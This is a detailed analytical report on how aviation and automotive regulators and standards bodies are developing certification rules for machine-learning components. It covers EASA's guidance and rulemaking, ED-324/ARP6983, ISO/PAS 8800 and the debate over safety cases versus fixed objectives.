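Different parts of aviation grade criticality on different scales. Aircraft systems have development assurance levels (DALs), of which A is the most demanding. Air traffic software has software assurance levels (SWALs), starting at 1. EASA lines them up against a common scale from AL 1 to AL 5. For each objective, the table has one cell per level, with three possible meanings:

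- The applicant should satisfy the objective with independence, which in aviation practice means that someone other than the developer checks the work.
- The applicant should satisfy the objective, without that extra condition.
- The applicant may decide whether to satisfy it.

DO-178C uses much the same system. EASA adds a second set of marks for the AI Level. Some objectives apply from Level 1A upwards, while others start at 1B, 2A or 2B. For example, only Level 2B involves a shared understanding of the situation between user and system, so an objective about building that understanding would make little sense for a system that suggests radio frequencies.

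The cells show whether an objective applies, but the same objective can also become stricter as criticality rises. Under DA-04, the applicant sets data quality requirements, including one on the separation of the training, validation and test sets. If the runway finder had a high assurance level, EASA would expect the sets to be strictly independent. For a less critical version, perhaps one that only highlights the runway on a display, EASA might accept some shared data between the test set and the other two. In its note on DA-04, EASA does not specify how much data could be shared or the level at which the relaxation begins.

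This concession is riskier than it looks, because any overlap inflates the test score. Failure has milder consequences at the lower levels, but the applicant still needs an unbiased score to know whether the system works. Allowing fewer test images would save effort without biasing the score in the same way.

Other objectives are no longer required as criticality falls. LM-04, on limits to the generalisation gap, appears to apply at the three highest levels and to become discretionary at AL 4 and AL 5.

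### What EASA will accept at first

The tables cover every assurance level, but EASA will initially approve ML components at only some of them. The limits are tighter for unsupervised learning, in which the algorithm searches unlabelled training data for structure.

| Common scale | Aircraft | Air traffic | Supervised learning | Unsupervised learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL 1 | DAL A | SWAL 1 | No | No |
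| AL 2 | DAL B | None | No | No |
| AL 3 | DAL C | SWAL 2 | Aircraft only | No |
| AL 4 | None | SWAL 3 | Yes | No |
| AL 5 | DAL D | SWAL 4 | Yes | Yes |

EASA will therefore not consider, for now, a network whose failure could by itself cause a crash. In the AL 3 row of its tables, EASA treats DAL C and SWAL 2 as equivalent, yet it will consider supervised learning at DAL C but not at SWAL 2 or at AL 3 itself. It does not explain this inconsistency where it sets the limits.

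EASA says it excludes the highest levels because operational experience with the guidance is still limited and because some of the most demanding objectives at those levels have no anticipated means of compliance yet. The second reason seems stronger. Experience with less critical systems can show whether companies can produce the evidence and whether inspectors can judge it. It is much weaker evidence about Level A, where failures must be so rare that years of service might not reveal one.

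EASA considers some of the methods for unsupervised learning even less mature, citing LM-04 as an example. If LM-04 is discretionary at AL 5, restricting unsupervised learning to that level largely avoids the problem.

In ordinary aviation practice, engineers can sometimes develop an item to a lower assurance level than the function it serves if an independent item backs it up. EASA will not allow such reductions for items inside an ML component until it has more experience, which makes the limits harder to avoid. For example, an applicant could not use a conventional checker in the same component to justify a lower level for the runway-finding network. However, if a system contains several ML components, the safety analysis can assign them different levels.

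Issue 02 also excludes online learning, in which a model continues to learn in service, and covers only models frozen at the time of approval. EASA gives no reason alongside this limit, but the W-shaped process, like AMLAS, is hard to apply to models whose weights change after testing.

Even if the model is frozen, new runway lights or a different camera could make the original images less representative. Under SA-02 and SA-03, the applicant should therefore decide before approval what data to record in service and which thresholds would show that a design assumption no longer holds. If the developer responds by retraining the network, that is a change to an approved design. Aviation rules already distinguish major changes from minor ones, but EASA notes that it may need new criteria for classifying changes that involve AI.

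## How aviation guidance is becoming certification rules

EASA can apply parts of Issue 02 to a single project through a special condition, an extra requirement for a product with features that existing certification standards do not cover. The company behind the runway finder would have to meet that condition to get approval. Another company might face a different condition, and neither could be sure of the terms before talking to EASA. In June 2024 the agency began work on rules that would apply to the whole industry.

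### From concept paper to regulation

EASA's *Terms of Reference for rulemaking task RMT.0742* name Issue 02 as the starting point and list 17 regulations and regulatory frameworks to amend, from the airworthiness of new aircraft to ground handling. The guidance has to pass through several stages before it binds applicants:

1. In a concept paper, EASA describes the evidence it expects.
2. In a notice of proposed amendment (NPA), it publishes draft regulatory text for comment. According to EASA's *Notices of Proposed Amendment (NPAs)*, the agency considers the replies before it issues an opinion or a decision.
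3. By its own decision, EASA adopts detailed specifications, which state what an applicant must achieve. Acceptable means of compliance (AMC) accompany them and describe a way to achieve it. An applicant can normally propose a different way.
4. EASA sends the European Commission an opinion that proposes changes to the regulations for each aviation domain, such as airworthiness or air traffic management. The Commission can then adopt those changes as binding law.

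EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026) gives these target dates:

| Work | Consultation | EASA opinion | Commission rules | EASA decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General specifications, AMC and guidance | Second half of 2025 | None | None | 2027 |
| Changes for the domains named in the EU's AI Act | First quarter of 2026 | 2026 | 2027 | 2027 |
| Changes for other domains, such as aerodromes | Fourth quarter of 2026 | 2028 | 2028 | None |

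No Commission regulation accompanies the general specifications, so they will have most of their effect later, when the material for each domain refers to them. EASA once planned a "Part AI", and a "Part" in European aviation law is normally an annex to a binding regulation. According to EASA's *MAB Minutes of the Meeting* (2025), the agency told national authorities in November 2025 that it had dropped this plan in favour of detailed specifications, a "soft law approach" that it considered more flexible and proportionate. It expected to make the later changes for each domain mostly through guidance material too.

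At the same meeting, Cyprus's representative asked whether rules due in 2027 would already be out of date. EASA replied that it was trying to speed up and was issuing special conditions for current AI technology in the meantime. It can also revise its own specifications, which are soft law, without waiting for the Commission to amend a regulation. The concern is still reasonable, because the first general specifications will rest on a concept paper from March 2024, which will be about three years old when they take effect. Spain's representative raised the need to train national inspectors. EASA answered that its current work focused on design and did not yet involve the national authorities, though later extensions might.

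### What the AI Act requires of aviation

Chapter III, Section 2 of the AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, including risk management, data governance, transparency and human oversight. These apply to aircraft indirectly, through Article 108, which amends the EU's basic aviation regulation so that the Commission must take the requirements into account when it adopts aviation rules on AI safety components. The company with the runway finder would therefore deal with EASA under aviation rules and would not need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

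Article 108 covers airworthiness, drones, and air traffic management and navigation services. It leaves out other domains, including continuing airworthiness (keeping aircraft safe after they enter service). EASA warned national authorities that the AI Act could apply in full to those domains, and said it was working with the Commission to widen the article. When France's representative asked about the purpose of these discussions, EASA answered that aviation-specific rules would spare companies from complying with the broader Act.

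The EU has since postponed the high-risk duties, which will now apply from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). This should make little direct difference to the runway finder, because the duties reach it only through aviation rules that EASA and the Commission have yet to finish. A delay in those rules is now less of a problem, however. The postponement matters more for the domains outside Article 108, because it gives EASA and the Commission more time to settle which regime applies there.

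### The first proposal: NPA 2025-07

EASA published NPA 2025-07 on 10 November 2025. It consists of an explanatory note and the draft specifications, called DS.AI, with their AMC and guidance. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported a three-month comment period, but EASA eventually accepted comments until 10 March 2026.

The proposal applies across aviation and covers AI that assists people (Level 1) or works in a team with them (Level 2). Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* describes it as technical guidance on AI trustworthiness, in line with the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

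The draft keeps much of Issue 02. As EASA described it to the training magazine Halldale for *Navigating the Runway*, the draft still classifies systems by their authority and adjusts the assurance requirements to the effect on safety. It also keeps the initial limit on criticality, the ban on learning in service, the data requirements and the monitoring after approval. A developer who has prepared evidence for Issue 02 should therefore be able to reuse most of it.

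The ethics objectives have changed more. At an International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) workshop, David Waller, EASA's representative in Southeast Asia, presented *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, which maps the eight ethics objectives of Issue 02 to Articles 9, 10, 13 and 14 of the AI Act. The objective on environmental impact is unchanged. The objective on over-reliance moves to the human-factors material, and the one on the user's interaction with AI moves to explainability. An existing objective, CO-05, covers whether the intended operation is acceptable.

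The mapping also helps to explain why an aviation safety agency has ethics objectives. Article 9 of the AI Act requires developers to look for risks to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety, and Article 10 requires them to examine data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. A safety assessment of an aircraft system would not normally cover fundamental rights or discrimination. These hardly matter for the runway finder but could matter a great deal for a tool that grades trainee pilots.

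The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, objects to part of this approach. It told Halldale that rules should not give AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical settings, and that regulators should certify AI to the same standards as any other aviation system. It also considers "black box" systems unsuitable. Level 2B conflicts with the first position because it lets the system make some decisions itself. The other two positions would exclude most neural networks if regulators applied them literally, whereas EASA accepts some opacity if extra protection compensates for it. The association's concern about the human role is reasonable, since a pilot who cannot tell why a system chose an action has little basis for overriding it.

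In September 2026, AVweb reported that EASA had not yet published its responses to the comments. EASA had also not yet published the second proposal, which will connect the general specifications to the existing rules for each domain. It had planned to consult on that proposal in the first quarter of 2026. Because the consultation is at least two quarters late, the plan to send an opinion to the Commission in 2026 looks unrealistic, and the 2027 target for binding rules looks doubtful.

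### Proposed Issue 03

While the first proposal went through consultation, EASA extended the concept paper. Proposed Issue 03, published on 3 June 2026, adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 systems. The rulemaking is still based on Issue 02, which covers none of them.

Each addition creates a different problem for the existing guidance. Reinforcement learning has no fixed data set to which the data objectives can apply, a problem York also met when it adapted AMLAS. Symbolic AI draws conclusions from explicit rules or a store of knowledge. Reviewers can read the rules, which removes the problem of untraceable weights, but the rules may still be wrong or incomplete. At Level 3, EASA explains, the user may supervise from a distance or not be present at all. The developer therefore cannot assume that someone will notice an error in time, and needs stronger evidence from the component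 itself or from automatic protection around it.

It is unclear when Level 3 will matter in practice. Andrew Mitchell of the flight school FTE Jerez told Halldale that EASA did not expect to approve Level 2 or Level 3A systems before 2035, or Level 3B systems before 2050. Forecasts this long are not very reliable because the technology is changing so fast.

The consultation on Issue 03 has closed, but on 5 December 2026 EASA still listed the document as "Proposed Issue 3". The accompanying "comment-response document" appears to be the form for sending in comments, not EASA's replies to them. EASA describes Issue 03 as the last concept paper under its current AI roadmap.

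### The industry standard, ED-324/ARP6983

Specifications and AMC can set out what a developer needs to show without giving every detail of how to do the work. For conventional software, DO-178C supplies that detail. EUROCAE and SAE International, an engineering standards body, are writing a counterpart for machine learning, numbered ED-324 by EUROCAE and ARP6983 by SAE. Companies, regulators and universities have contributed to the joint committee since 2019.

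The committee presented a draft to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in August 2025. The basic unit in SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) is the "machine learning constituent", one or more models together with the data processing they need to run. This is close to EASA's AI/ML constituent. The ordinary system standards apply down to the boundary of the constituent, and the new standard applies inside it. Developers first carry out a functional hazard assessment of what could happen if each function failed. The result determines which objectives apply and whether the developer may use the standard.

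The standard's first issue covers supervised learning with frozen models, up to DAL C for aircraft and SWAL 2 for air traffic systems. Under Issue 02 of its guidance, EASA will not yet consider any ML component at SWAL 2, so an air traffic supplier could follow the standard completely at that level and EASA would still not accept the application. EASA allows unsupervised learning at the lowest level, but the standard does not cover it. The standard also leaves out human factors and information security, so an applicant would need EASA's own objectives for those.

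In the presentation, the committee considers a deployed model to be software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. For a component that may miss a runway in some frames, "correct" can only mean that it meets its stated performance. The committee also treats safety in machine learning as the same as performance at agreed thresholds. York's researchers distinguish the two, which matters because a model can meet an average threshold and still fail many times in a row, like the stop-sign detector that fails for 50 consecutive frames in low sun. The hazard assessment reduces this risk only if engineers use its results to set thresholds that account for such runs of errors.

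The standard is behind schedule. The first SAE ballot, which ended in April 2025, produced about 1,800 comments. The committee then planned a second ballot for March 2026 and publication in June. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited further comments until mid-September 2025. In October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the standard as a draft, targeted for 31 December 2026. EUROCAE plans to publish reports on human factors and security the same day. The supporting information, the use cases and a study of reinforcement learning are due in June 2027, so early users may have to apply the standard for six months without its worked examples.

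### The FAA's approach

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) is much less detailed than EASA's guidance. It distinguishes learned AI, which stays fixed after training, from learning AI, which continues to change in service. It favours starting with lower-risk uses, gaining experience, and relying on industry standards where possible. This makes ED-324/ARP6983 especially important in the United States, where the FAA has not published an equivalent of EASA's 130 objectives.

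The two agencies also describe the technology differently. The FAA warns against treating AI as a person and wants responsibility to stay with the people who design and use it. EASA classifies some systems by how they "cooperate" or "collaborate" with the user. These categories are useful for studying how people share work with a machine, but the wording could obscure who is accountable for failures.

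The FAA has also sponsored work on a more general basis for approval, the Overarching Properties. This approach bases approval on three properties of the finished product rather than on a list of development activities. Intent means that the defined behaviour is what the users need. Correctness means that the product behaves as defined in foreseeable conditions. Innocuity means that anything in the product beyond what the defined behaviour requires has no unacceptable effect. An applicant could argue for the first two with requirements reviews and tests. Innocuity is harder to show for a neural network, because nobody can identify which weights the requirements did not call for. Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, notes that the report presenting these properties is not official guidance.

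*What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, July 2026) described the FAA and EASA as still developing guidance to adapt existing standards. The two agencies are trying to coordinate, and Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* that their leaders would regularly review certification pathways and flight-deck automation.

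### The first certification projects

The best-documented attempt to certify an ML component is PilotEye, which Daedalean developed with the American avionics company Avidyne. It uses cameras and a neural network to spot other aircraft, including gliders and drones without transponders, and warn the pilot. According to Future Transport News' *Behind the Scenes*, Avidyne applied to the FAA in December 2021 for a supplemental type certificate, which approves a modification to an existing type of aircraft. EASA agreed to validate the project at the same time.

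The expected date has moved repeatedly. Warwick's *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification* gave early 2025. By June 2025 the regulators had completed two of four audits, and AIN's *Situational Intelligence Certifiable AI Empowering Pilots* (2025) gave the end of that year. In aviation software projects, the four audits usually cover planning, development, verification and final approval. If this project followed the usual order, the regulators had not yet audited the test evidence, which is the least familiar part for a learned component.

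In October 2025, the pilots' organisation AOPA reported that no regulator had yet certified safety-critical AI for civil aviation. According to CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*, EASA's AI programme manager, Guillaume Soudain, mentioned early 2026 as a possible approval date for a traffic-detection system. It appears that no approval had been announced by early December 2026, five years after Avidyne applied. Soudain also said that EASA was working on several other AI projects, including special conditions for large aeroplanes.

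PilotEye is a fairly favourable test case. It advises a pilot who is still expected to keep a visual lookout, and its developers aim for DAL C, the highest level EASA will currently consider. Daedalean also worked with EASA on the study that shaped learning assurance, so an approval would be only limited evidence that a company that had not done so could follow the guidance. Bas Gouverneur, Daedalean's chief executive, told AOPA that nobody had started testing the new concepts in practice before this project. EASA is therefore drafting general rules before it has certified any ML component.

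## ISO/PAS 8800: extending the automotive safety standards

Carmakers were selling cars with pedestrian detectors that used machine learning well before any standard covered them. They already had safety processes for electronic systems, with hazard analyses, reviews and several levels of testing. The ISO committee for vehicle electronics therefore decided to fit machine learning into those processes instead of designing a new one for it. ISO/PAS 8800 tailors or extends ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions, and ISO 21448, which covers functions that work as built but not well enough.

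Experts from 17 countries developed ISO/PAS 8800, according to UL Solutions (2025). In the introduction, ISO explains that detailed requirements were not possible because the uses of AI vary widely and the technology changes fast. The document instead gives principles for writing an "assurance argument" (much the same as a safety case) for each project.

### Malfunctions and insufficiencies

ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions in a car's electrical or electronic systems. A malfunction may result from a random hardware fault, such as a failed memory cell, or a systematic one, such as a coding error in every car of the same model. Chen and colleagues trace the standard to IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics.

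Engineers rate each hazardous event on three scales: how badly it could hurt people (severity, S0 to S3), how often the situation arises (exposure, E1 to E4), and how hard it is for the driver or others to avoid the harm (controllability, C0 to C3). The ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D, with D the most demanding. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the table that the standard uses to assign the level, but adding the three numbers gives the same result. A total of 10 means D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. Events with a lower total, or with a severity or controllability of zero, need only ordinary quality management (QM).

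A higher ASIL requires stricter design and validation and a lower probability of hardware failure. O'Brien (2025), in *AI & Safety in Automotive Applications*, notes that engineers generally agree that hardware should be analysed quantitatively and software qualitatively. A pedestrian detector fits this division poorly because it is software with a measurable error rate.

ISO 21448 covers hazards that can arise without a fault. For example, if low sun hides a pedestrian from the camera, the detector may miss the person even though every part works as built. Engineers call the sunlight a triggering condition and the detector's weakness a functional insufficiency. The standard also covers foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who stops watching the road because the car can brake by itself. These concepts don't depend on machine learning, so the committee had good reason to build on the standard.

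Under ISO 21448, engineers must examine the remaining risk whenever both severity and controllability are above zero. (Abbaspour and colleagues write at one point that either is enough, but their worked example uses both. This makes more sense, because an event that hurts nobody needs no further study.) Engineers then judge the risk against an acceptance principle, such as that the new function must be at least as safe as a competent human driver or the system it replaces.

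Abbaspour and colleagues, engineers at the chipmaker Qualcomm, show how ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 can impose different requirements on the same feature. Their example is a feature for hands-free motorway driving. On a similar road near a motorway, the car misidentifies the road as the motorway and offers the feature. The driver accepts, and the car leaves its lane and hits something. Ratings of S2, E2 and C2 add up to 6, so ISO 26262 requires only QM, but ISO 21448 still requires a study of the remaining risk. They then assume, without measuring it, that this risk is too high, but the example still shows that a QM rating is no reason to skip the safety analysis of an ML component.

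### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds

ISO/PAS 8800 addresses malfunctions by adapting ISO 26262 where its methods do not suit a learned model. In a draft from August 2024, ISO listed the affected parts as part 4 on systems, part 6 on software and part 8 on supporting processes. The code that rescales the camera image can still go through the ordinary software process.

ISO/PAS 8800 proposes a causal model of insufficiencies that links root causes to errors and errors to their effects on safety. Suppose the training images include nobody in a wheelchair. The network gives wheelchair users low scores, the post-processing discards their bounding boxes, and the car does not brake. Engineers can address the root cause by requiring that the images include wheelchair users, and the error by adding a second sensor. The specification uses the model to derive safety requirements and risk-reduction measures.

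ISO/PAS 8800 also applies to some systems outside ISO 21448, which covers functions that depend on sensing the surroundings. ISO's example is an engine control unit that uses AI to improve performance. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) works through a similar case, a model that estimates a battery's remaining charge. It applies only ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 because the system has no complex sensors. The pedestrian detector depends on sensing its surroundings, so it needs all three documents.

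### Clauses 7 to 15

Despite the name "Publicly Available Specification" (PAS), the text is not free. ISO sells its 172 pages for 227 Swiss francs. The main work is in clauses 7 to 15, whose tasks and results are as follows, according to ISO's contents list and the summaries by O'Brien and Abbaspour and colleagues:

| Clause | Task | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| 7. AI safety management | Organise the safety work and adapt a reference lifecycle, including repeated rounds of development | A safety lifecycle for the AI system |
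| 8. Assurance arguments | State the context, combine different kinds of evidence and evaluate the reasoning | The assurance argument |
| 9. AI safety requirements | Turn the safety requirements allocated to the AI system into measurable ones | Refined requirements with metrics and thresholds |
| 10. Technology and architecture | Choose the AI technology, the design and the development measures | A design with measures against known weaknesses |
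| 11. Data | Derive dataset requirements from the AI safety requirements, then analyse and check the data | Dataset requirements, datasets and records of the checks |
| 12. Verification and validation | Test the component alone, then within the larger system | Test results for each safety requirement |
| 13. Safety analysis | Find possible errors, their causes and ways to prevent or limit them | New or revised requirements and safety measures |
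| 14. Operation | Watch for safety-related events in the field and respond to unacceptable risks | Field data, an updated argument and re-approved changes |
| 15. Confidence in tools | Examine the software used to build and train the model | Grounds for trusting that software |

The order is only approximate, because teams do much of this work in parallel. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) describes the argument in clause 8 as an activity that spans the whole lifecycle. An annex gives an example argument for supervised learning. In the 2024 draft, this example includes "assurance claim points", where the team explains why an assumption, a step of reasoning or a piece of evidence deserves confidence. For example, if a test report shows that the detector finds 95% of pedestrians, the team would explain at the claim point why the test images and labels are good enough to trust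 that figure.

Clause 13 covers how a particular AI system could produce a dangerous output, whereas the vehicle-level hazard analysis that comes before ISO/PAS 8800 covers what could hurt people and how badly. Engineers can use familiar methods such as fault tree analysis, which works backwards from an unwanted event to its possible causes. The contents list also includes safety analysis based on test results, so if the system repeatedly missed cyclists in tests, engineers could look for the cause in the data or the design.

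Clause 14 covers more of a car's working life than York's SACE does. Manufacturers need a process for assuring safety in operation and must periodically re-evaluate the safety argument. Abbaspour and colleagues say that manufacturers must approve a retrained detector again before release.

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes a shift of attention from the implementation to data and tools, which Clause 15 reflects. A fault in a training library could affect every network that a company builds with it. However, ISO/PAS 8800 offers no specific guidance on tools that themselves use AI. If a company used one network to label images for another, it would depend on its dataset checks to catch labelling mistakes.

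### From a missed pedestrian to an AI safety requirement

The route to a requirement for the pedestrian detector starts outside ISO/PAS 8800, because ISO leaves hazard and risk analysis to vehicle-level work under the other standards. With illustrative figures, it could run as follows:

1. Engineers identify the hazardous event. A pedestrian steps into the road, the driver does not react and the car does not brake. They rate it S3, E3 and C2, which gives ASIL B.
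2. They consider the causes. A broken camera circuit falls under ISO 26262. A network that misses someone in low sun falls under ISO 21448, and the ratings mean that the team must examine the remaining risk.
3. They write a requirement for the whole braking system: at up to 60 km/h on a wet road, the car must stop before it reaches the pedestrian.
4. They calculate the stopping distance. The car travels at 16.7 metres per second. If the brakes take half a second to respond and then slow the car by 4 metres per second every second, it needs 16.7 × 0.5 + 16.7² / (2 × 4), or about 43 metres.
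5. They work out how much time the detector has. If it must recognise people from 50 metres away, the car has 7 metres to spare, which it covers in about 0.4 seconds. A camera recording 30 frames a second takes 12 frames in that time.
6. They allocate a requirement to the AI system. If the tracker needs six detections before it triggers the brakes, the detector must report the pedestrian, in the correct position, in at least 6 of the first 12 frames after the person comes within 50 metres.

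Seven missed frames out of the 12 would violate this requirement, however well the detector performed on average. But the requirement sets no limit on how often such a failure may happen, and *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* objects that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes someone has already derived that limit from the vehicle-level target.

Under clause 9, the team then refines the requirement. Abbaspour and colleagues demonstrate this for the hands-off feature, whose detector must decide whether the car is on a permitted road. They begin with safety properties. For robustness, the detector must lose less than 1% of its accuracy when the satellite position is wrong by up to 5 metres. For fairness, accuracy may differ by no more than 2% between urban, suburban and rural areas. The pedestrian detector could have similar limits for rain and glare, and for differences in accuracy between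 adults, children and wheelchair users.

The next requirements come from safety analysis. In the hands-off example, the detector calculates its confidence at least five times a second. If its confidence falls below 0.80, the car must alert the driver and begin to slow down within 100 milliseconds. An emergency-braking system has no equally simple fallback, because braking whenever the detector is unsure could cause a rear-end collision. Its engineers might instead require a radar to confirm uncertain detections.

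Abbaspour and colleagues also add requirements for known weaknesses and for the equipment around the model. The car must check its camera calibration every ten minutes, give less weight to a sensor that stops sending data for more than 200 milliseconds, and update its map at least once a day.

One requirement in this example sets two limits that do not quite agree. The detector must classify the road correctly at least 99% of the time and make no more than one false classification in ten hours. At five classifications a second, it would make 180,000 in ten hours, so a detector that was 99% accurate could make 1,800 mistakes. The two limits may apply to different things, such as single readings and final decisions, but the requirement does not specify this. Abbaspour and colleagues present the example as a proof of concept and report no tests of a real detector against it.

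ISO/PAS 8800 is easier to apply if the carmaker or its supplier trains the model. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) examines large language models in vehicles, including a hazard in which the car steers too late. It finds the solutions in ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 incomplete. ISO/PAS 8800 covers value alignment, the problem of making a model pursue what people actually want, in only a few short sections. One suggested method is reward modelling, which requires expensive further training. A carmaker that buys a finished model may have no access to its internals and would have to rely mainly on checks outside the model.

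### Status and conformity

ISO publishes a PAS when an industry needs a document quickly, and agreement among the experts in a working group can be enough to publish one. For a full International Standard, ISO (2026) requires at least 75% of voting national bodies to approve first the draft and then the final version. ISO must turn a PAS into another kind of document or withdraw it within six years, so ISO/PAS 8800 has until December 2030.

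ISO is already preparing a successor. It decided in February 2026 to revise the document, and by March it had abandoned an idea for a new PAS in two parts. On 7 October it registered two projects for full standards, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1*, on definitions and concepts, and *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2*, on general requirements. Part 2 will apply to any AI technology, and later parts can add detail for particular methods, such as machine learning. This structure could partly solve the problem that kept the committee from setting detailed requirements in 2024, because the committee could revise the part on one method without reopening the rest. Both projects are so early that publication is probably years away.

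No regulator currently has to approve a company's use of ISO/PAS 8800, and ISO does not certify products. Companies can assess their own work or hire an independent assessor. A company that claims compliance with ISO 26262 must meet every applicable requirement or justify any exception. Clause 5 of ISO/PAS 8800 sets out its own conditions for claiming conformity.

Deciding what counts as meeting them is harder. O'Brien, who works for the certification company exida, says the industry has not yet agreed on how to show, for example, that a developer has reduced the risk from AI to an acceptable level. This leaves companies free to develop their own techniques, but two competent assessors could reach different conclusions about the same detector. exida sells help with this problem, so it has some interest in emphasising it. Still, ISO's decision not to set detailed requirements makes such disagreements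 likely.

### The general framework for industry

In January 2024, ISO and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, published the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 for makers of factory robots or process-control systems, who cannot simply adopt a standard for cars. At the time, established functional-safety standards did not deal with AI, and some explicitly prohibited it. India has adopted the text unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

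TR 5469 classifies AI in two ways. Its usage levels describe what the AI does:

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Possible example in a car |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety-related system, where it can make automated decisions | A pedestrian detector that can trigger the brakes |
| A2 | Part of a safety-related system, but makes no automated decisions | A network that diagnoses a dirty camera lens |
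| B1 and B2 | Used only in development, with or without automated decisions | A tool that generates test scenes |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | A route planner that avoids crowded streets |
| D | Fully separated from the safety function | A music recommender |

The technology class describes how far existing safety standards apply. The standards are sufficient for Class I. They cover Class II only partly, but developers can add methods that reduce the risk enough. For Class III, nobody yet knows a suitable set of methods. One component can contain parts in different classes. For example, the libraries that carry out a network's arithmetic may be in Class I, while the trained network is more likely to be in Class II or III.

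The boundary between Classes II and III is the important one for the pedestrian detector, and also the least certain. A developer who believes that testing and a backup sensor are enough will choose Class II, but an assessor who disagrees could choose Class III for the same network. ISO/PAS 8800 applies whenever engineers can foresee allocating safety requirements to the AI, which corresponds to usage levels A1, A2 and C. Because it does not use the classes, it avoids the argument over them, but the developer still has to show that the methods are sufficient.

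As O'Brien points out, TR 5469 contains no requirements, so a company cannot conform to it. The planned successor, the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series, should change this. Work on Part 1, which contains the requirements, began in February 2025, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence* project page. The series will cover AI inside safety functions, conventional safety functions that protect against an AI system's errors, and AI tools for developing safety functions. According to BSI, the British standards body, the series will also discuss in general terms how security threats can affect safety. Comments on a committee draft of the examples, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, closed in April 2026.

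Developers will use TS 22440 alongside existing functional-safety standards, much as carmakers use ISO/PAS 8800 with ISO 26262. O'Brien also expects the next version of IEC 61508 to turn the material in TR 5469 into requirements. Because ISO 26262 grew out of IEC 61508, those requirements could eventually influence the car industry's standards.

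## Safety argument or fixed objectives: which gives better grounds for trust

Suppose the runway finder's developers report that it locates the runway in 97% of test images. Under AMLAS, they must also argue that this figure, the test images and the test computer are good enough for safe use. EASA asks for much the same evidence under separate numbered objectives, but leaves mostly implicit why meeting them all should make the system safe. Its closest equivalent to an overall argument is the applicant's judgement of the remaining risk under SRM-01. Under ISO/PAS 8800, developers must both complete a lifecycle of set tasks and make an argument that draws on the results.

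### The case for an explicit argument

The 97% figure is evidence about real landings only if the test images resemble what the aircraft will encounter. A safety case has to state and defend that resemblance. A compliance table may list the test result and the data review in separate rows without requiring anyone to connect them.

Arguments also suit new technology, because a regulator can write good fixed objectives only after seeing how earlier systems failed. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins illustrate this in *Safety Cases* with the McDermid Square, a diagram from a 2007 British defence standard. In the diagram, the less familiar the problem or the solution, the more extensive and independent the argument and evidence need to be. They suggest that a clearer argument would do very little for the safety of conventional wheel-braking software in a piloted airliner, but would reduce incidents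 with software that taxis an unmanned aircraft by itself. Nobody has yet tested these hypotheses. If they are right, DO-178C could be adequate for the braking software even if a similar list of objectives is inadequate for the runway finder.

### Nimrod and the case against

In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had written a safety case for the aircraft in the preceding years. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that this safety case was essentially paperwork and almost worthless as a safety tool. Its writers had assumed that an aircraft with decades of service must be safe, and they missed the danger of hot-air pipes close to fuel.

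Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and rename them "risk cases", so that their writers would concentrate on managing risk instead of assuming safety. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* therefore goes too far when it presents his review as finding that safety cases in general helped to cause the loss by creating a "culture of paper safety".

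The best-known critic of the whole approach is Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT. Leveson (2011), in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, restricts the term "safety case" to an argument for why a system is safe. Under that definition, bias is almost built in. Leveson (2014), in *NYTimes*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, summarised the main objections:

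- **Confirmation bias.** People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to notice evidence that it is and overlook the rest. Reviewers have the same bias.
- **Expertise.** Regulators would need to understand any kind of argument or analysis that an applicant might choose. One European regulator told Leveson that the systems in his industry had become too complex for regulators to understand, so they accepted applicants' probability calculations. Leveson asked how they could know whether the calculations were right, and he had no answer.
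- **Staff.** Britain had about as many offshore inspectors as oil rigs, and Norway had about 100 compliance staff for 105 installations. The United States had about 60 inspectors for 3,500, or one for every 58.
- **Evidence.** Few objective studies had compared safety cases with other forms of regulation.

Leveson prefers prescriptive rules based on what has worked before, and added in a follow-up message that following a required process avoids confirmation bias because the applicant does not select what to tell the regulator. This is doubtful for machine learning. An applicant under EASA's objectives still defines the operational design domain and chooses the test images, and a team convinced that its runway detector works may collect too few images taken at dusk. Machine learning also has little past practice on which to base prescriptive rules.

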